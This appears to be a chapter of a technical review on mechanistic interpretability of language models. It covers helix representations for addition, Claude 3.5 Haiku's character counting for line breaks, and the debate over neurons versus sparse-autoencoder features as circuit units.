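### Numbers on a helix

Parts of ordinary addition are modular, even though the sum doesn't wrap around at 113. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and whether the sum is odd depends only on whether each number is odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles that would make use of this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

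After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers repeat strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens, and a straight line for overall size. This gives nine quantities for each number a:

a, and then cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spring, so the researchers say that the model represents numbers on a generalised helix. To check that the model uses it, they patched the vector for a number into a run with a different number and measured how much the logit of the right answer recovered. At the best layer, the model's actual vector raised the logit by 8.34, the helix alone by 7.21, the nine directions in which the vectors vary most by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Those nine directions did better than the helix for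 multiplying by 1.5 and for division that drops the remainder, so the models probably represent something else about numbers as well.

If GPT-J adds with the Clock method, it works out 36 + 59 by adding angles on each circle and subtracting full turns of 360 degrees:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
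| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

In theory, the last circle could identify 95 among the numbers below 100, but 94 is only 3.6 degrees away, so a little noise would be enough to mix them up. The circles with shorter periods separate such neighbours. If every circle counted equally and scored candidates by cosine, as in the toy network, 95 would score 4 and 94 only about 1.1. The nearest rival would be 85, with 3.8, because it differs from 95 only on the last circle. The number 195 would tie with 95, and only the straight line could separate them.

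In GPT-J, 11 of the 20 important heads bring the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described the inputs of individual neurons as waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with these waves, the model kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that the chosen neurons supported.

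But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices into one. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, and treat the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock method. That helix is much better evidence of how the model represents the answer than of how it computes it, since the Pizza method or a suitable set of heuristic neurons might produce the same helix. The sum's helix also accounted for less of the model's behaviour in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may be due to that model's gated neurons.

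### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, as they had for the Dallas question. The graph has two main paths. On one, features for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the first path's estimate can be off by several units without making the answer wrong.

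Both accounts fit this graph. The features resemble heuristics about ranges and remainders, and the last-digit path carries the same information as a circle with period 10. The step that combines 6 and 9 is a look-up, much like using a memorised addition table, but the table needs only 100 pairs of digits instead of 10,000 sums.

Haiku reuses this look-up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model is about to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same feature helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45. A stored list of sums written with plus signs couldn't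 explain either case.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that longer conversation contained the same rough and last-digit paths as before, but no carrying step. The researchers propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

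### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions that seem ideal for the Clock. Months repeat in a cycle of 12, and Llama-3.1-8B represents them in a circle at the position where the prompt mentions a month. It could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating six steps around this circle.

To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical discussion of this result, compares this process to sending months through a base-10 "calculator". Feucht and colleagues found the same method for weekdays and hours of the day.

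They first located the parts of the residual stream that carry the month, the number to be added and the result. To do this, they searched for a small set of directions that, when copied alone from one prompt to another, changed the answer as expected. At the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month worked almost every time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the result worked instead. The same happened with weekdays and hours, and something similar happened with plain sums, which suggested that a single MLP was doing the addition for all of them.

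Feucht and colleagues then swapped results between tasks. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across such swaps, the model gave the expected month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and none made the model name a month. Circles without a reliable signal for overall size would be expected to produce the extra 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small.

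The swaps also showed the source of some errors. The model often gets questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. In 63% of swaps from questions it had answered wrongly, the copied result was still the correct sum, which is 30 for this question. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June.

#### Twenty-eight neurons

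Feucht and colleagues picked out the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write most directly to the result. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these 28 and set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy was 86%. Most of the remaining loss of accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, so a few neurons with long periods are probably missing from the set.

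The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 that is active when the first number is 6 is also active when that number is 16. Each neuron writes to the circle for its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions within each group add up to an arrow that points to the angle for 22 on that group's circle, so no single neuron has to represent the sum.

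Two of the neurons track whether the result is odd or even. Without them, the model shifted probability from the correct answer to the numbers just above and below it, as the 94 and 95 example suggests.

To steer the model, the researchers also trained probes only on plain sums to find the circles, then used them to rotate the model's representation during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to match the new sum, but this required making the signal ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that later layers also rely on other information.

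### How far the two accounts agree

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that finds an algorithm and work that finds heuristics. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B partly support both views. A neuron that is active when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is a heuristic of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. It also belongs to a group that together computes an angle on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's account requires. Even a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 could be part of a wave with a long period, though Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features cover only some of the rules they found.

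The word "bag" is therefore misleading for addition in this model. The groups write to circles at right angles to one another and do the same job for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is more organised than a collection of unrelated rules. But the evidence that the model uses the Clock in the strict sense, multiplying sines and cosines, is still incomplete. Gated neurons suit the Clock because they multiply two factors. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one of the numbers into each factor. In plain sums, however, all 28 read both numbers into both factors, and nobody has yet shown that the products amount to the trigonometric identities.

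The studies also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each one were not important for any other. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one layer of one model, and didn't work out how later layers turn 14 into February. *Addition in Four Movements* also mentions separate groups of neurons for each decimal place, and heads in a 7-billion-parameter model that pass on a carry. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a related task, points out that one model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

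Models' mistakes provide some indirect evidence of how they do arithmetic. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random guesses. A model that tracks parity separately from the exact digit would make such errors. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such pattern, though they also got far fewer problems right. By contrast, an earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite found that wrong digits in long additions are usually off by one and occur where it is hard to tell whether to carry.

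### Where the circles come from

Language models learn to arrange numbers in circles without being programmed to, although most of their training text isn't arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to the statistics of ordinary text, but finds two things to explain.

The embeddings of numbers contain Fourier spikes, which are unusually strong repetitions at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, Mamba, and word vectors that predate the transformer. They also found them without using a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are presumably more common than others, which alone would produce a repeating pattern.

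The other is whether the remainders are usable, meaning that a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary for this but not sufficient. A spike can appear because numbers ending in 5 differ on average from numbers ending in 6. But if the numbers within each group vary much more than the averages do, no linear probe can separate the groups. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes could not find the last digit in its embeddings. Fourier spikes are therefore poor evidence that a model can use the remainders. This objection does not apply to the patching experiments on GPT-J and Llama, because they changed the models' answers.

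To find out what makes the remainders usable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and altered the text in various ways. They scored the probes with

score = (accuracy - chance accuracy) / (1 - chance accuracy)

so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For the last digit, the unaltered text gave a score of 85.4%, which means that the probe was right about 87% of the time.

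| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2% |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0% |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged with those from another text | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | about 0% |

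The spikes remained after all of these changes, but usable remainders depended on which words appear near which numbers and which numbers appear near each other. This difference affected later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on additions of six and nine digits, the one trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one trained with random numbers. The circles formed smoothly during training on text, in both their spikes and their usable remainders, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

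The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also affects the results. The transformer scored 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running sum as in a transformer, was enough to give it usable remainders.

The tokeniser had the largest effect when Fu and colleagues trained models on nothing but addition. Their tokeniser splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, so in a nine-digit sum the model has to predict each block separately:

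block of the answer = (block of a + block of b + carry) modulo 1,000

This is modular addition, like the toy task, and with either optimiser the models learned the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly. When every number had at most three digits and fitted into one token, the task was not modular. The frequencies then varied with the optimiser and the random starting point, and probes for the remainders did little better than chance.

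The periods come from the base in which people write numbers. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the remainders were unusable. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the factors of the base. A sum modulo 10 splits into independent sums modulo 2 and modulo 5, but a sum modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

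## Counting characters to break a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where each line ends, so it has to compute whether the next word fits. A person can see how much space is left, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has.

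*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. In one prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number in the prompt is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so Haiku writes the word. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku usually broke the lines correctly from the third line onwards.

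The researchers outlined the circuit using an attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt. Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines, and combines the two to estimate how many characters remain. It then compares this estimate with the length of the likely next word. Attention heads do much of the arithmetic here, whereas in the addition circuits they fetch the numbers and MLP layers add them.

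### How heads add up lengths

An attention head averages what it copies, so it is not obvious how one could compute a total. Take a line that starts "men are created". With their spaces, the three tokens have 3, 4 and 8 characters. A head that attended equally to all three would output something proportional to their average, 5, instead of their total, 15. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. The head gives every token since the last line break the same small share of its attention, say 0.05, and puts the rest on the newline token that ended the previous line, where it copies nothing:

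output = 0.05 × (3 + 4 + 8) + 0.85 × 0 = 0.75

The output now grows in proportion to the number of characters. If each token takes 0.05 of the attention from the newline, this works for up to 20 tokens, after which there is none left to take.

Haiku's heads use the newline in a similar way, but each makes only a rough estimate. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens, whose embeddings contain information about their length. One head in the first layer makes this switch after about four tokens:

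| What the head attends to | Counts it promotes | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Recent tokens, mostly short | 10–35 | above 40 |
| Recent tokens, mostly long | above 40 | 10–35 |

If the head no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must have about eight tokens. At about five characters per token, that is about 40 characters, which is the head's default estimate before it corrects for short or long tokens. The method therefore depends on a learned statistic, the average token length.

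Other heads switch at different points, so together they cover the whole line. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicted the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. With 11 heads from the first two layers, R² rose to 0.97, because the later heads refine the earlier estimate. Gurnee and colleagues left MLP layers out of this part of the analysis because the heads affected the count four times as much as the MLP layers did.

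Unlike induction heads and name movers, which copy something already in the prompt, the counting heads produce a number that isn't written there, and no single head could produce it accurately.

### Why the count lies along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. A linear probe could also predict the count from the residual stream after the first few heads, with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the model stores the count in the simplest way, along a single direction with larger counts further along it, because a linear probe finds the best single direction even if the model uses several.

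Layer normalisation keeps vectors at a standard size, so suppose that no vector may be longer than 1. The table shows the advantage of a curve by comparing three ways to place 150 evenly spaced counts.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from -1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, one turning ten times as fast | 4 | 0.30 |

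On the straight line, a little noise would be enough to confuse 42 with 43. As with the circles for addition, the fast circle separates neighbouring counts, and the slow one separates counts 15 apart, which fall at the same point on the fast one. Closed circles would make 1 and 150 neighbours, whereas Haiku's curve has two ends. A combination of circles still describes the real curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

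The drawback of the extra bends is that, in the example, counts 15 apart are more similar to each other than counts 8 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of pattern, which they call ringing, in Haiku. They showed that it arises whenever many ordered points must fit into a few dimensions while staying close only to their neighbours. Haiku's count is also far from exact, since classifiers trained to read it were typically off by about five characters.

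Years and dates lie along similar curves in language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the curve for historical years from how often words occur together. That explanation can't apply directly to character counts, because the counts don't appear in the text.

Two interventions showed that Haiku uses the curve. Setting the six dimensions to zero in one early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The researchers then changed the count on the "aluminum" prompt by swapping one average for another:

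new vector = old vector - average for the true count + average for the chosen count

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of each earlier line at the newline that ends it. It seems to measure this width much as it measures the current line, but with a partly different set of attention heads. The researchers didn't work out how it combines several lines into one limit. In the "aluminum" prompt, the earlier lines have 49 and 47 characters. These lines and the words that follow them show only that the limit is between 49 and 52, so "aluminum" might fit.

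A group of attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads detect the end of a line by comparing the current character count with the line width. A boundary head forms its query from the count and its key from the width stored at the newline. Its query and key matrices rotate the count and width curves relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the highest cosine similarity between count and width directions from about 0.25 to almost 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such alignment.

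On a single circle with 150 counts, each character is a turn of 2.4 degrees. If a head rotates the count by five characters, its attention score is proportional to

cos(2.4° × (width - count - 5))

The score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. A single direction wouldn't work, because the score would then be proportional to count × width and, for any given width, would keep rising with the count, even past the end of the line. Other comparisons, such as choosing the greater of two numbers in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, may not need a curve.

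One boundary head isn't enough, because its output can be nearly the same at different distances from the end of the line. The first of the three heads that Gurnee and colleagues describe in detail can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The others rotate the curves by different amounts and are most sensitive at other distances:

| Boundary head | Remaining characters where its output changes most |
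|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve that separates all these distances. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variation. As with the count, removing these dimensions mainly harmed newline prediction, and changing the estimate they encode changed whether Haiku broke the line. Haiku has several such sets of about three heads each, in different layers.

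### Deciding whether the next word fits

The estimate of the remaining space doesn't depend on the next word. Later in the model, "break predictor" features combine this estimate with features for the word Haiku is about to write. On the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature in the graph is a break predictor. It receives input from a "say aluminum" feature and a feature that detects the approaching end of the line, then raises the newline's logit and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word just fits.

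Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in dimensions almost at right angles to each other. Adding the two vectors therefore preserves both quantities, and a single linear test can compare them:

break the line if length of next word > characters remaining

If 8 characters are left on the line, "aluminum" doesn't fit because it takes 9, counting the space before it, so the line ends. "Tin" takes only 4, so it fits. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a test to real text using three dimensions, it reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the test would rank them correctly 91% of the time. Some of its errors occur because Haiku predicts a different word from the one that follows.

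This account covers only the most likely next word. A more thorough method would shift the probability of every word too long for the line to the newline. Haiku doesn't appear to do this, based on a test in which the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt and compared the predictions. They didn't explain how Haiku handles words made of more than one token, or cases where several words of different lengths are plausible.

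### Misleading the count

Knowing which heads count characters helped the researchers find inputs that disrupt them. In ordinary text, some of these heads attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, they may instead attend to the marker "@@", a sensible place to start counting in that format. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended less to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break.

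Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. Most of the few that badly disrupted the prediction resembled code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more. The "@@" marker also affected a different task, in which Haiku chose the shorter of two pieces of text. Haiku's choices suggested that it measured one of them from the "@@" onwards.

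These errors are good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the researchers chose "@@" by studying the heads. The errors also show that the counting relies on learned cues about where a line begins. These cues are usually right but can fail in an unfamiliar setting.

### Ten features or one curve

The researchers first found the character count represented by ten features. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider for larger counts. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths place the count between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the 150 average vectors closely, though with slight kinks.

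Both descriptions are accurate, but the features make the comparison with the line width look more complicated than it is. A diagram with ten features for the count and ten for the width could need up to 100 connections to describe one boundary head, while a description using curves needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort a "complexity tax". They still needed the features to find the curve, because their earlier attempts with probes and patching had looked for the wrong quantities.

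Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that feature-finding methods often divide curves less neatly. Some features cover a narrow part of the curve while others overlap, so the curve is hard to recognise from any one feature. Changing a single feature may also push the model's vector off the curve, which could explain why such interventions often work poorly. In Haiku, however, feature sets of three different sizes divided the character count in much the same way.

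### Line breaks and countdowns in other models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the table shows the share of line breaks it predicted, how well a linear probe could read the character count at the best layer, and how much of the variation between counts three dimensions captured at that layer.

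| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe R² | Best layer | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |

The curve therefore also appears outside Haiku, though in these models it is flatter and clearest in later layers. Even the largest version of GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410M, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more than size. Probes can recover the count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the larger one predicts far more of the line breaks, so probe accuracy alone doesn't show how well a model predicts them.

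In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provided causal evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without using the correct line breaks as training targets. The model's average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

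Most of the improvement must have come from changes the training made besides cleaning up the curve, because copying the cleaned-up curve alone into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The original model's errors are therefore not mainly due to noise in those three dimensions.

A similar mechanism helps Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write sentences of a given length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) used prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt and respond at overlapping distances from the end of the sentence. Their queries and keys lie on matching curves, like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

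The model can also infer the target length. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model ended a third at about the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted an earlier end for the third. This patching shows that the model stores the target length at those closing marks. The evidence for the three heads is less direct because it comes from measuring their attention and outputs.

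The researchers then searched ordinary text for places where the outputs of layer 18's heads resembled those near the end of a sentence of fixed length. They found such places towards the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haikus. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the model might use the countdown there, but the examples don't show that its predictions depend on it.

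## Whether the parts of a circuit are neurons or learned features

Every account of a circuit depends on a choice of unit, and researchers have described GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit using three different units. A description in terms of whole heads and layers is short but doesn't explain how the MLP layers compare two numbers. A description in terms of single neurons shows that the comparison is a sum over ten or more of them. Transcoder features divide the comparison differently, into pieces such as a feature that is active only for start years from about 6 to 14.

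All three descriptions can be accurate, and smaller units give more detail but make the diagram longer. Neurons and features are about equally fine-grained, so the choice between them depends instead on whether single neurons have functions that a person can understand. For several years, most interpretability researchers assumed that they usually don't.

### The case for learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, gives a much-cited example. According to Anthropic's summary, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Readers would learn very little from seeing such a neuron in a circuit diagram.

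Superposition would explain such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. These features interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If 10 other features are active at full strength while the model reads one, the noise is about √10 × 0.03, or a tenth of the signal. With 250 others, it is half the signal. Features in superposition should therefore be rarely active, and a method that searches for rarely active features might recover them.

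A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this search. It takes a vector x of the model's activations and rebuilds it from a large set of features:

feature activations: f = ReLU(W_enc (x - b) + c)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are learned constants. In the classic design, training minimises

squared length of (x - x̂) + λ × sum of the feature activations

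The second term keeps most features off. Transcoders have the same form, but they approximate an MLP layer, so their features represent steps in a computation and not just parts of a vector.

The autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 features from the one-layer model's 512 neurons. They included separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and HTTP requests. Anthropic found that such features were largely the same in different models. Learned features also score higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives this as the main reason the field prefers them. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku use learned features.

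However, finding more features than neurons doesn't prove superposition, because researchers choose how many features to look for. Anthropic compares this number to a knob that gives a finer view of the model as it is turned up. An autoencoder with room for 4,000 features may split one broad feature into ten narrow ones even if the model never uses them separately.

### What the learned features miss

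The reconstruction is never perfect, and the usual way of reporting the error makes it look small. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) proposed measuring the error as an equivalent loss of training computation. Putting the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in training take the most computation. Leo Gao, who works on autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed. Neel Nanda thought the point seemed true but said the conversion into computation is hard to do well. The problem is worse for circuit studies, which need autoencoders or transcoders in many layers.

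The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on its random starting weights. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among autoencoders' known failures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an autoencoder finds the model's one true set of features, though the shared ones may still be real.

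Two further faults distort circuit diagrams. In splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature stays off when a more specific one is active in its place. A "city" feature might stay off for "Paris" because a "Paris" feature is active, and anyone reading the graph would conclude that the model had not detected a city. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post, notes that autoencoders have also done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts in models.

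### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research group Transluce, skipped the second model and traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They began with subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They scored each neuron with

score = (activation on this prompt - activation with the subject's number changed) × effect of one unit of activation on the logit difference

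They calculated the effect with attention and other non-linear parts held fixed, as in an attribution graph. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the rest to their averages and ran the original model.

A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and it was as small as the circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had used the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from the entries of that vector were about 100 times as large as those built from activations. Each neuron's activation has a special status because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas engineers could rotate the whole residual stream, including the output vector, adjust the weights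 to match and get the same predictions.

The connections are harder to reduce to a short list than the neurons. Even the best method needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. The main test also ablated only neurons and let the attention heads run as usual, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism for agreement.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question on the version of the model trained to chat. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five predictions, apart from 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with learned features in Haiku:

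| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| "capital" | 6 |
| "state" | 6 |
| "Dallas" | 2 |
| "Texas" | 2 |
| "say a capital" | 4 |
| "say Austin" | 3 |

Changing the strength of any group of neurons except "state" changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, varying a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

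The agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is good evidence for the two-step mechanism. It is weaker evidence that neurons are easy to interpret, because the researchers knew the six categories in advance and left 234 neurons out of the diagram. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Neurons and learned features may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", since they read and write nearly the same directions as one neuron and are active when it is. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and for these features it only recovers neurons already in the original model.

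### The claim that most neurons have one job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the classic examples of superposition in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and Chris Olah thought the feature was being stored there for later layers to read. He now thinks they misread this circuit, because nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

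He proposes that when a neuron in a language model seems to do unrelated jobs, those jobs are usually connected by how the neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic.

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because the two can do different things in gated models. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

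These percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. An auditor who looked only at strong activations would count one job, but would count several related jobs if weaker activations were included. The percentages also depend on the auditor's tools. Some of this neuron's "unrelated" activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which a tool that looked only at the preceding text had missed. The auditor must also decide whether to count similar idioms in two languages, for example, as one thing or two. Cammarata makes these points himself and treats the number as a rough indication.

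In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started that year judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

### Testing the descriptions

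In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents studied individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and the researchers tested these in several ways:

- A judge model that had only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
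- The judge's predicted activations, used in place of the real ones, recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative, because random text is an easy contrast. A description of just "American states" would separate text about Colorado from random text but not from text about Utah. The 73% figure is more impressive, because that test involves predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token and checking the effect on the model. But it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

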